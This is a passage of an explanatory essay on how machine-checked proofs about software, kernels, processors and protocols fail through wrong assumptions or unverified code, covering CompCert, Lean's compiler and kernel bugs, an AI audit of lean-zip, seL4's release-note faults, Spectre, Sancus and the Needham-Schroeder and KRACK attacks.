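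These omissions apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the affected registers. But some expansions overwrote the register holding the return address, the place where execution resumes after the current function ends. In functions that call no others, many compilers save time by leaving the return address in its register instead of copying it to memory. CompCert does this only on PowerPC, and only in part. If a developer had added the optimisation for RISC-V, the proof would have needed to show that nothing in such a function overwrites the return address. Coq would have accepted that proof because the Coq file omitted the overwrites, and a function using one of those pseudo-instructions would have returned to the wrong place.

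A wrong component specification can therefore be harmless for years and become dangerous when someone makes a correct change elsewhere. Checking the released compiler's output could not have exposed this error, because the error had not made any of its output wrong. Someone would have had to compare the list of registers with what the expansion actually did.

Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematically testing every printing and expansion case. They also propose replacing the general copy operation with several narrower ones, each with a fixed list of overwritten registers, and letting verified code choose among them. They think researchers have put too much effort into the logical foundations and too little into mundane code like this. Their evidence is limited to bugs that people noticed in one compiler and its variants. This is a real limitation because the known bugs involve rarely used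 instructions, where other bugs could go unnoticed.

### Assumptions about the processor and memory

A specification can be wrong even when it follows the manufacturer's manual. The Kalray processor has a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address, where an ordinary load would stop the program. CompCert-KVX's model of the instruction also returned 0 for invalid addresses, but it counted any address just past the end of a block as invalid. The processor manages memory in larger units called pages, and if such an address falls on a page the program may use, the load returns whatever is there. An optimisation that relied on getting 0 could therefore have been proved correct and still failed on the processor. The developers changed the model so that the result is "undefined", which permits any value.

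CompCert also assumes that malloc, the C function that reserves memory, always succeeds. On a real machine it can fail, and careful programs check for that. An optimisation that removed the check would be correct under CompCert's assumption, but Monniaux and Boulmé know of none in CompCert that does so.

### A statement proved true that comes out false

CompCert's verified code calls some functions that people wrote directly in OCaml, including the one that assigns values to registers. In Coq, a programmer introduces such a function with an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Monniaux and Boulmé use a tiny example to show how this can go wrong:

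1. An axiom introduces a function f and states that its result is always at least 3.
2. The programmer defines g(x) as the test "is f(x) at least 3?" and proves that g(x) is true for every x.
3. When Coq translates the program into OCaml, the programmer supplies a version of f that always returns 0.
4. The translated g tests whether 0 is at least 3, and returns false.

In the notation A, S ⊢ G, the environment assumption A is that f(x) ≥ 3 for every x, S is the definition of g, and G is that g(x) is always true. The proof of G from A and S is correct, but the OCaml function makes A false, and here G is false too.

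Monniaux and Boulmé extend the example with a function h that returns f(x) − 3 and treats the results 0, 1 and 2 as impossible. With the same faulty f, the program enters a branch the proof had ruled out and stops with an error. They consider this the better outcome because the user at least learns that something is wrong.

Checking an axiom for contradictions catches only some mistakes. Suppose a programmer means to introduce a constant below 10 but types "below 0". No natural number is below 0, so the axiom contradicts the rest of the logic and lets Coq prove anything. The programmer can guard against this by giving a number that meets the condition, such as 0 for "below 10". But this shows only that a suitable constant could exist. The OCaml code may still supply 11, because the translation keeps only the number and discards the condition.

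A proof can depend on an assumption that is never stated as a condition. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function always gives the same result for the same argument, so Coq can prove that two calls to a function f with the same argument return equal results. If the OCaml version of f returns the number of times it has been called, the results differ and the proved equality is false.

CompCert contains no axioms about what its outside functions return. It treats the register assignment as a suggestion that other code can check. Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert bug caused by such axioms or by the translation into OCaml.

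### The same mismatch in Lean

Lean users have run into real versions of the f example. A Lean function has a logical definition, which proofs are about, and compiled code, which the computer runs. The two should agree. Lean's native_decide command runs compiled code and accepts the result as a proof, so a disagreement between the definition and the code can produce a contradiction.

On 31 October 2025, Irving (2025) reported a bug in Lean's compiler in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*. The bug affected unsigned 64-bit integers, which run from 0 to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and wrap around, so 0 − 1 gives the largest value. Lean's proof checker correctly established that an expression equivalent to 0 − 1 had this value, but the compiled code returned 1. Combining the two results produced a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. A developer had a fix ready within five hours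 and said that simply writing a function for 0 − x would have revealed the bug. Irving had found this bug, and an earlier one like it, through the unit tests of a numerical library. A proof about that library would not have revealed either bug, because proofs use the logical definition rather than the compiled code.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found a fault in Lean while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the fault, which was in the function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory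 fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

Neither bug was in Lean's proof checker. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for the Fermat "proof" included an extra one added by native_decide. Mathematicians can keep the compiler out of their trusted computing base by avoiding native_decide, but someone who wants to run a verified program usually has to trust the compiler.

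### lean-zip

Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved theorems about it without human help. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers describe the result as a conversion of zlib that passed the test suite and whose code the AI proved correct. One of the main theorems, in its original form, covers all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level:

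decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The slides give a newer version of the theorem, which lets the caller choose the maximum output size instead of fixing it. Both versions cover only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, so neither applies to a damaged file or one that an attacker has constructed by hand. A pair of functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy both versions, though lean-zip also has proofs about its compression format and checksums.

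*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a programmer had an AI agent, Claude, look for vulnerabilities in lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, including compression and the extraction of several kinds of archive. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib. Special builds of the program checked for memory errors. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found four inputs that caused crashes, but no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

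This is strong evidence that the code is safe, but weaker evidence that the theorems made it so. Lean's type system prevents many of the memory errors the fuzzers were testing for, and Claude attributed much of the result to the type system. A Lean program with no theorems might have done nearly as well on this test.

Claude did find a memory fault in the Lean runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 holding information about the array. It does this sum in 64 bits. A ZIP file states how much compressed data it contains, and a malicious file of only 156 bytes can state the largest possible number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The sum is then:

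24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

The computer keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the sum, which leaves 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, too few even for the array's own 24 bytes of information, and then reads data from the file as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 more. This is a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, and attackers can sometimes use one to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and any Lean program that let a file or a user choose the size of a read could be exposed. In Lean's logic, adding 24 to a natural number always gives a larger one, but the runtime's C++ code did not preserve that property.

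The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which had no theorems. It tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in the file, without comparing that number with the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program makes this comparison first. The same check in lean-zip would also have stopped the malicious archive from triggering the overflow, but the bug in the runtime would still have affected other programs.

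The post's title, "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", is arguably misleading because it suggests that a proof was wrong, and none was. Every lean-zip theorem will still hold after the developers repair the runtime and add a check to the archive reader. The post acknowledges that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. It is also inconsistent about what was verified, first describing the stripped-down program as purely verified code and later explaining that no theorem covered the archive reader.

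The answer to the objection is that people run whole programs. Someone whose computer has been taken over by an attacker will not care which layer contained the fault, particularly if the program was advertised as proved correct. This has some merit, but it supports a complaint about the advertising more than it supports the title. The theorems proved in Lean cover compression and decompression functions, not all of "this program", and both the slides and the title blur the difference.

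Some engineers avoid Lean's compiler. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert, a Lean library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. According to Lean's slides, SampCert's developers built their own tool to turn the Lean code into a deployable program. They now have to trust that tool, which does one narrow job, and fewer people are likely to have tested it than have used Lean's compiler.

### When the proof checker is wrong

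The proofs in the cases above were valid. In July 2026, however, Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the developers' account. Lean users define new types of data by listing the ways to build a value, and a definition may place the new type inside another, such as a tree that contains a list of trees. To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original definition had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. A carefully chosen piece of nonsense in that position led to a proof of "false". De Moura classes this as a programming mistake in the kernel, with no flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

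Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads it checks those parameters first. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore endangered people who accept proofs from strangers or AI systems. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommended for checking such proofs, was also vulnerable. So was lean4lean, a second checker whose own correctness proof was still incomplete. De Moura says finishing the relevant part of that proof would have exposed the bug. The copy of Nanoda that accepted the false proof was a week old, and Nanoda's developer had already fixed the separate fault that let the proof through.

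The developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the report on 28 July and released corrected versions that day. They declined to restrict the programming features that the attack used. An attacker could bypass those features by writing a compiled proof file directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura had a near-counterexample. A researcher at OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in security, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them, although nobody had tried to use them to pass off a false theorem.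 However, the September release notes from Lean (2026) describe three further ways to prove "false", and Nanoda accepted the false proof that one of them produced.

Another of the three began in the runtime, which Lean's proof checker, the kernel, relies on to manage memory. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object so that it can free the object when nothing needs it. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its limit, causing the kernel to use memory that had already been freed, and could turn this into a false proof. Checkers that did not use Lean's runtime were unaffected. The same release also requires a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to unsound results.

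None of this changes the assessment of CompCert much. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug found in Coq each year, but consider it very unlikely that honest developers would accidentally hit one, fail to notice, and so prove a faulty optimisation correct. Lean's developers, who also have to guard against deliberate attacks, have included four extra checkers since October, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which also assumes that its underlying set theory is consistent.

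Con-leche still runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which de Moura considers the most likely places for any remaining bugs that could let it accept a false proof. The developers therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a separate compiler and runtime, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that relies on a fault in Lean's runtime would be very unlikely to get past both versions.

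## What went wrong at the edges of verified kernels and processors?

The programs in the previous sections all run on top of an operating-system kernel, which has full control of the machine and decides what every other program may use. A fault in the kernel can invalidate proofs about the software above it. The best-known attempt to rule out such faults is seL4, a microkernel that does only the jobs that need full control, such as switching between programs and dividing up memory. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Its developers completed a machine-checked proof of seL4's C code on 29 July 2009.

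The central guarantee is functional correctness, which, according to seL4's summary of the proofs, means that the C code behaves exactly as specified. This rules out buffer overflows, the use of null pointers (addresses that refer to nothing) and several other common errors. The security guarantees build on this result. Integrity means that an application cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authorisation. A further guarantee, availability, prevents one application from interfering with another's access to resources.

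These guarantees hold only if people set up the system in certain ways. For example, they must not give two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. The guarantees also cover only particular configurations, each a build of the kernel for one kind of processor with certain options switched on. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification effort, did not announce the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026. The version of seL4 that runs on several processor cores at once is still unverified.

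seL4's developers compile it with GCC rather than CompCert. Heiser (2026) describes GCC as having hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably some bugs. A separate set of tools then proves that the machine code does the same as the C code. Where this check is available, GCC is no longer part of the trusted computing base. However, the check relies on other provers, including Z3, which seL4's developers trust less than Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant they use for the C code.

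### What the proofs assume

The first assumption in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. Kernel programmers need assembly, which is written directly as processor instructions, to enter and leave the kernel and to control the hardware. seL4 has about 340 lines of it for ARM processors and a similar amount for others. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, because it starts from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent initial state. The verified code comes to about 10,000 lines.

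Some of the assembly code manages caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and the kernel sometimes has to make the processor discard those copies or write them back to main memory. Another cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), stores translations from the addresses that programs use to physical locations. If the kernel takes memory away from a program but leaves the old translation in the TLB, the program may still be able to reach that memory. The proof assumes that the cache-management code is correct and that its operations don't affect the kernel's own behaviour. The developers note that the second assumption, in effect a frame condition, holds if the kernel uses the operations correctly.

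The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation, so a wrong translation entry could change what the kernel reads. The developers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. The proof checker confirms those conditions but cannot check whether the set is complete, so the developers ask readers to trust them that it is.

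Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor (direct memory access, or DMA). A network card may do this to store incoming packets. If a faulty driver gives the card the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel, and no property of the kernel's code will prevent it. The proof therefore assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly. Some machines have hardware that restricts which addresses a device can reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations takes it into account. *What the Proofs Assume* concludes that engineers must verify the drivers of DMA devices for the proof to apply to the whole system.

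The processor and memory chips must also work as modeled. Confidentiality further depends on the model including every channel through which information can travel, an assumption the developers say they know is false. Their proof covers channels in which one program leaves information in the kernel's memory for another to find, but not timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes.

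### Faults in the release notes

In more than 15 years of testing and use, according to seL4's summary of the proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code and assumption outside the proofs, even in verified configurations. The summary does not list them, and detailed public accounts are few. The most useful are the security sections of three sets of release notes, by seL4 (2024), seL4 (2025) and seL4 (2026), which describe seven faults:

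| Fault | Fixed in | Consequence | Verified configuration affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer used when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor (multicore Arm) | 13.0.0 | Crash | No |
| Cache operation on memory without write permission (64-bit Arm) | 13.0.0 | Crash | No |
| Cleared memory not written through to main memory (some Arm hardware) | 13.0.0 | Old contents still readable | Not stated |
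| Wrong records of virtual processors (x86) | 14.0.0 | Crash | No |
| Cache operation on memory with no mapping (32-bit Arm) | 16.0.0 | Crash | Yes |
| Jump to an address the attacker chooses (64-bit x86 virtual machines) | 16.0.0 | Attacker controls the kernel | No |
| Register not kept separate between virtual machines (Arm) | 16.0.0 | One virtual machine can change a value in another | Yes |

The crash on 32-bit Arm had been in every earlier version of seL4, and it shows how a false assumption can affect code that matches its specification. Programs in seL4 hold capabilities, which are tokens that give them the right to use something, such as a piece of physical memory called a frame. To use a frame, a program maps it, meaning that it gives the frame an address through a page table. The crash takes four steps:

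1. A program maps a page table and then maps a frame through it.
2. It unmaps the page table, which removes the frame's address, but its capability for the frame still records the old mapping.
3. It asks the kernel to perform a cache operation on the frame.
4. The kernel passes the old address to the processor. Nothing is mapped there, so the processor raises a fault in the middle of the kernel's work, and the whole system stops.

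The seL4 proof assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, but one such operation stopped the kernel. The two most common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components the capabilities needed for the attack, but a program with the right to allocate raw memory could get them.

The fix was to check that the frame is still mapped. Because the kernel's code lacked this check, one could fairly count the crash as a defect in the verified code, which is claimed to have had none since 2009. The developers instead attribute it to a false assumption, since the specification did not require the check. Both descriptions are accurate, but the claim of zero defects holds only under the developers' description. The tests also missed the crash, even though seL4's summary describes cache handling as one of the more heavily tested areas. Two years earlier, the developers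 had fixed a similar crash on 64-bit Arm, where the kernel requested a cache operation that the processor does not allow on read-only memory. The notes at the time correctly stated that this fault did not affect 32-bit Arm.

The other fault in verified configurations involved PAR_EL1, the register where Arm processors store the result when an operating system requests an address translation. When seL4 switches between virtual machines, it has to save the registers of the one it is pausing, and it did not do this correctly for PAR_EL1. An operating system could request a translation, be paused, and resume to find another machine's value in the register, which is a small breach of integrity. The fault affected verified configurations because the proof assumes that switching between threads works correctly. *What the Proofs Assume* does not list this switch by name, and a reader would have to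 recognise it as one of the "direct hardware accesses" in the entry on assembly code.

The unverified configurations had worse faults. Version 13.0.0 added support for 64-bit virtual machines on x86 processors. Until version 16.0.0, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together make the kernel run code of their choosing, which gave them control of the whole computer. A proof of functional correctness rules out errors like the null pointer in the multicore Arm version. Engineers who choose seL4 for its proofs and then switch on an unverified option may lose the protection they wanted.

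Less information is available about faults in the boot and assembly code. According to seL4's notes for version 12.0.0, the boot code put information for the first program in the wrong place when that program's image ended close to a particular memory boundary. Version 12.1.0 changed the order of checks in the RISC-V assembly code because, according to its notes, the kernel could treat an exception, such as an invalid memory access, as a request from a program. Neither entry mentions verified configurations, but the proofs do not cover boot or assembly code in any configuration. Version 16.0.0 works around a compiler error in which GCC 14.2 mistranslates the RISC-V call that a program uses to give up its turn on the processor.

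Some wrong assumptions did no harm. To keep certain translations permanently in the TLB, seL4 used instructions for the Cortex A8 processor on the Cortex A9 as well, though the A9's documentation does not include them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported the problem. As far as the developers could tell, the processors had ignored the instructions, and the kernel had worked properly without them.

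Writing further proofs has also exposed faults. Two engineers working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm independently found that the kernel could undo a change to a virtual machine's timer. Work on proofs about a configuration for real-time systems exposed several of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0. Later in 2026 the developers released version 17.0.0 after auditing the code that the proofs leave out, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. The number of known faults outside the proofs partly reflects how hard people have looked, and it was still rising in 2026.

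### Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre

The faults so far were mistakes in seL4's code or in the tools that compile it. Hardware can also violate a kernel's assumptions, even when the kernel's programmers have followed the manufacturer's documentation.

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed closely in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in a neighbouring row and some of their bits change. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) points out that proofs about software implicitly assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. On vulnerable memory, a program may be able to change data that it has no permission to write. seL4's integrity theorem would still be valid, but its conclusion would not hold for that machine. *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges a similar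 problem with cosmic rays, which can change bits at random. An attacker using Rowhammer causes the changes deliberately and can keep trying until a useful bit flips.

Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, exploit the way modern processors save time by starting on later instructions before determining whether they should run. If they should not, the processor discards their results, so the program computes the right answer. But the discarded work has already brought data into the cache. Reading cached data is faster, so a program that times its own memory accesses can work out what the processor loaded.

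Meltdown breaks the assumption that a program cannot learn the contents of memory it has no permission to read. When a program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory, an affected processor begins calculating with that byte before the permission check takes effect. The processor then cancels the read, but data loaded during the calculation remains in the cache, and its position can reveal the byte.

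Spectre gets around checks in the program itself. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with two lines of C:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
  r = a[i]; }
```

The condition ensures that the program reads from the array a only when the position i is inside it. One could model this code and the data cache, and prove that the code can change only the parts of the cache that may hold i, r or the array. Suppose the array has 100 entries and i is 5,000. Under the rules of C, the program reads nothing from a. But if i has often been in range before, the processor may predict that it is again and load whatever is stored 5,000 places after the start of the array. When the comparison fails, the processor leaves r unchanged, but the load has already changed a part of the cache that the proof said would stay the same. In a full attack, the code uses the loaded value to choose a second address, so an attacker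 can also work out the value from the cache.

Someone could add this guessing to the model and prove a more accurate theorem. Murray and van Oorschot reply that another processor feature missing from the model could come to light the following year.

Neither attack contradicts seL4's proofs of functional correctness or integrity, because neither changes the kernel's data or makes it compute a wrong result. But both break confidentiality in practice. The proofs had never covered timing channels, so anyone who had read the assumptions knew about that gap, but not how much information might escape through it. They could know that a program may learn a little from another's timing without knowing that a program can read the kernel's memory byte by byte.

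The developers responded in April 2018 with version 9.0.0 (seL4 release notes, 2018). To guard against Meltdown on 64-bit x86 processors, the kernel keeps most of its memory out of the address map while ordinary programs run, leaving only a small area through which they can enter the kernel. The release also added protection against Spectre attacks on the kernel. seL4's feature table lists both protections as unverified when they first appeared, so users whose processors violated the proof's assumptions had to rely on code that no proof yet covered.

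Murray and van Oorschot also discuss a model that differs from real processors because ARM's manual leaves some behaviour unspecified. Khakpour and colleagues proved that programs on ARMv7 processors cannot pass each other information through registers or memory. They used a formal description of the instruction set that other researchers had tested extensively against real chips. But in some situations the manual calls an instruction's result UNKNOWN, meaning it can vary from one moment to the next. In the formal description, UNKNOWN always stands for the same unspecified value.

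This would let someone prove that an instruction with an UNKNOWN result gives the same result each time, which is false. The Coq proof that two calls to a function must return the same result makes the same kind of mistake when the OCaml version counts its calls. A reader would have to study about 7,000 lines of definitions to find the mistake about UNKNOWN results. Murray and van Oorschot think Khakpour and colleagues' theorem is probably unaffected, because the manual forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing anything a program could not otherwise learn. Testing a model against real chips therefore shows that it is accurate enough for a theorem only if the tests concern the property the theorem is about.

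Few people outside the field read proofs this way. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free". The second result for "seL4 proofs" was the project's explanation of why the proofs do not guarantee this.

### Two small processors with security proofs

seL4's proofs take the processor as given. Other researchers have proved properties of the processor design itself, for chips small enough to describe in full. *Remote Attestation* (2021) compares two such designs, both for cheap devices connected to the internet. Sancus, introduced in 2013, lets several companies run software on the same device while keeping each company's module and secret keys separate from the rest. VRASED, from 2019, does a narrower job called remote attestation, in which a device uses a secret key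 to prove to a distant computer what software it contains. Both restrict access according to which code is running, so that only the attestation code, for example, can read the key.

The original Sancus did not allow anything to interrupt a protected module, known as an enclave. This made it hard for the system to respond promptly to outside events, but allowing interrupts can leak information. A processor normally finishes its current instruction before it handles an interrupt, and some instructions take longer than others. An attacker who sends an interrupt at a chosen moment and measures the delay may therefore learn which instruction the enclave was running. If a secret bit determines which instruction the enclave runs, the delay can reveal that bit.

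*Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020) presented a design, later called Sancus_V, that was meant to allow interrupts without such leaks. The paper defines one model of Sancus without interrupts and another with them, and proves full abstraction between the two. Roughly, this means that if an attacker cannot tell two enclaves apart on the original processor, an attacker who can also use interrupts cannot tell them apart on the new one. The theorem shows that adding interrupts gives attackers no new way to learn an enclave's secrets, provided that the processor and the attacker match the models, but it does not show that the enclave keeps its secrets.

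In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens showed that both Sancus_V and VRASED were open to attack despite their proofs. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a later study of Sancus, reports that Bognar et al. found differences between Sancus's formal model and its implementation that led to a number of attacks. A full-abstraction theorem is especially sensitive to such differences because it concerns everything an attacker can observe. A single instruction that takes one cycle longer on the chip than in the model may be enough to let an attacker distinguish two enclaves.

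Bognar and colleagues also traced failures to attacker powers that the models left out and to errors in the deductions. Leaving out a power resembles seL4's assumption about DMA, except that seL4's developers tell users to keep DMA devices under control, while real attackers may still use a power that the model omits. The seL4 faults above came from the premises or from code that no proof covered, not from errors in deduction.

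Researchers later used ALVIE, a tool that learns a processor's behaviour by experimenting on it, to find another leak in Sancus_V. The processor resets when software breaks its memory-access rules. This stops the offending program at once, but an attacker can see the reset. If an enclave breaks a rule only when a secret bit is 1, the reset reveals that bit.

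## How were security protocols and cryptographic code broken despite proofs?

Some of the attacks on Sancus_V used attacker capabilities missing from its model. Proofs about security protocols can have the same gap. A security protocol is an exchange of messages in which two computers confirm each other's identity, and usually agree on a secret key, over a network that an attacker may control. A proof that a protocol is secure depends on assumptions about what attackers can do, how the participants behave and who holds which keys.

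### A dishonest participant

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed their public-key protocol in 1978. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Each party also picks a nonce, a random number for one-time use. Apart from the messages that fetch public keys from a server, the protocol has three steps:

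1. A encrypts its name and a nonce, N₁, with B's public key and sends them to B.
2. B encrypts N₁ and its own nonce, N₂, with A's public key and sends them to A.
3. A encrypts N₂ with B's public key and sends it back.

Only B can read the first message, so when N₁ comes back, A concludes that B is there. B concludes the same about A when N₂ comes back.

Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), using rules for working out what each participant may believe after each message. They derived that each party ends up with a secret that it believes only the two of them share. One rule says that if a participant has recently said something, the others may conclude that the participant believes it. The logic therefore assumes that participants are honest, and Burrows and colleagues said that they were not dealing with untrustworthy ones.

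In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack by a participant, called I here, who has a legitimate public key. The attack begins when A chooses to contact I.

| Step | Who sends to whom | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to I | A's name, N₁ | I |
| 2 | I to B, posing as A | A's name, N₁ | B |
| 3 | B to I, thinking it is A | N₁, N₂ | A |
| 4 | I to A | The message from step 3, unopened | A |
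| 5 | A to I | N₂ | I |
| 6 | I to B, posing as A | N₂ | B |

The intruder, I, cannot read the message from step 3, but A decrypts it, mistakes N₂ for the intruder's nonce, and sends N₂ back in a form the intruder can read. B now believes that only A and B know both nonces, but the intruder knows them too. If B is A's bank, the intruder may be able to send it instructions in A's name.

A and B followed the protocol exactly, and nobody broke the encryption. The derivation was valid, but it assumed that participants were honest. That was perhaps reasonable on one organisation's network in 1978, but it is false on the internet. Lowe fixed the protocol by adding B's name to the second message. A expects a reply from I, so it stops when it sees B's name.

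The same logic had made a different assumption easy to spot. Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper also contained a protocol in which a server issues a fresh key for each conversation. To complete the derivation, Burrows and colleagues had to add the premise that B takes any key it receives to be new. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had shown in 1981 that this was unsafe, because an attacker who obtains an old key can replay the message that delivered it. Readers could question that premise because it was listed, while the assumption of honesty was built into the rules of the logic, where fewer people would think to look for it.

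Lowe later defined more precisely what such a protocol should achieve, a property called injective agreement. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) quotes his definition in full. If A completes a run of the protocol, apparently with B, then B must have been running it, apparently with A. The two must agree on the data, and each of A's runs must correspond to a different run of B's. The 1995 attack violates this property because B completes a run apparently with A, but A was running the protocol with I.

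### A key installed twice

WPA2 protects the traffic on many Wi-Fi networks. A device and a router start with a shared secret, which may be the Wi-Fi password, and exchange four messages called the four-way handshake. In the first two messages, each side sends the other a nonce, and both sides compute a session key from the nonces and the secret. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The device confirms this to the router in the fourth message.

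In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the WPA2 handshake authenticates the two parties and keeps the session key secret, though Cremers and colleagues call it a set of proof sketches. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could decrypt WPA2 traffic without learning the password. They called this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

The attack exploits the way WPA2 encrypts data. For each message, the device combines the session key with a nonce, here a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, to produce a stream of random-looking bits. It then flips the bits of the message wherever the stream has a 1. If two messages use the same key and nonce, they use the same stream, and combining the two encrypted messages cancels it out:

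(message 1 ⊕ stream) ⊕ (message 2 ⊕ stream) = message 1 ⊕ message 2

The sign ⊕ stands for this bit-flipping operation. Someone who knows or can guess the first message can now read the second.

An attacker can cause such a repeat by sitting between the device and the router and blocking the fourth message. When the router receives no reply to its third message, it sends that message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to 0, so its next messages reuse nonces.

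*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) points out that the attacks do not violate the properties that researchers had proved. The session key stays private, and both parties are who they claim to be. But keeping messages secret also requires that nonces never repeat. The encryption relied on this assumption about its environment, and nobody had proved that the handshake would keep it true.

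The problem was worse in versions 2.4 and 2.5 of wpa_supplicant, a common Wi-Fi program for Linux. These versions installed an all-zero key the second time, apparently because the Wi-Fi standard suggests clearing the key from memory once it is installed. Vanhoef and Piessens estimated that 31.2% of Android devices were vulnerable to installing the all-zero key.

Cremers and colleagues give three reasons why the 2005 proof could not have revealed KRACK, each sufficient by itself. In that proof, Changhua He and colleagues did not model the properties of the encryption. They modelled the handshake as a straight line of messages, without the repeats that reset counters. They also included only one of WPA2's counters, the one for group messages, and stated that it always increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard. Somebody could have found this last error by comparing the statement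 with the standard.

The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. Nobody had proved that any of these repairs worked, and a year later the same two researchers got around both their own and the IEEE's.

Cremers and colleagues therefore built a much more detailed model for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols and for proofs that none exist. The model covers repeated messages, key renewals and a sleep mode that some of the later attacks used. It also gives the attacker the new power to learn a key by seeing two different messages encrypted with that key and the same nonce. Nonce reuse does less damage in reality, so a proof against this attacker also covers weaker ones.

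Without the repairs, Tamarin finds the KRACK attacks. With two of Vanhoef and Piessens's countermeasures, it proves that the keys stay secret and that the handshake achieves injective agreement. These countermeasures require a device never to reset the nonce of a key it is already using, and to delete its group key before going to sleep. The proof has about 70 lemmas, or intermediate results, and most of them take seconds. Two lemmas stating that devices never reuse nonces, the part that earlier researchers had left out, take up nearly all of the roughly two hours of computing.

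The new theorem also has limits. Cremers and colleagues did not settle whether an attacker can make a device reinstall a group key, which could let the attacker replay group messages. They also analysed the standard, not the products that implement it. In the Kr00k vulnerability, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after the device had disconnected, contrary to what the standard leads people to expect. *What a Mesh* (2026), a formal analysis of the handshake in WPA2's successor, WPA3, uses separate models for the messages between the two parties and for the states inside a single device. It also proposes patches to the standard.

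### A server that connects to itself

TLS 1.3 secures most connections on the web. A server usually identifies itself with a certificate, but two machines can instead use a pre-shared key, a secret both received beforehand. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) lists the properties this should provide if the key is hard to guess, including secrecy of the session keys and authentication of the other party. It also states a previously implicit assumption that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never switch roles.

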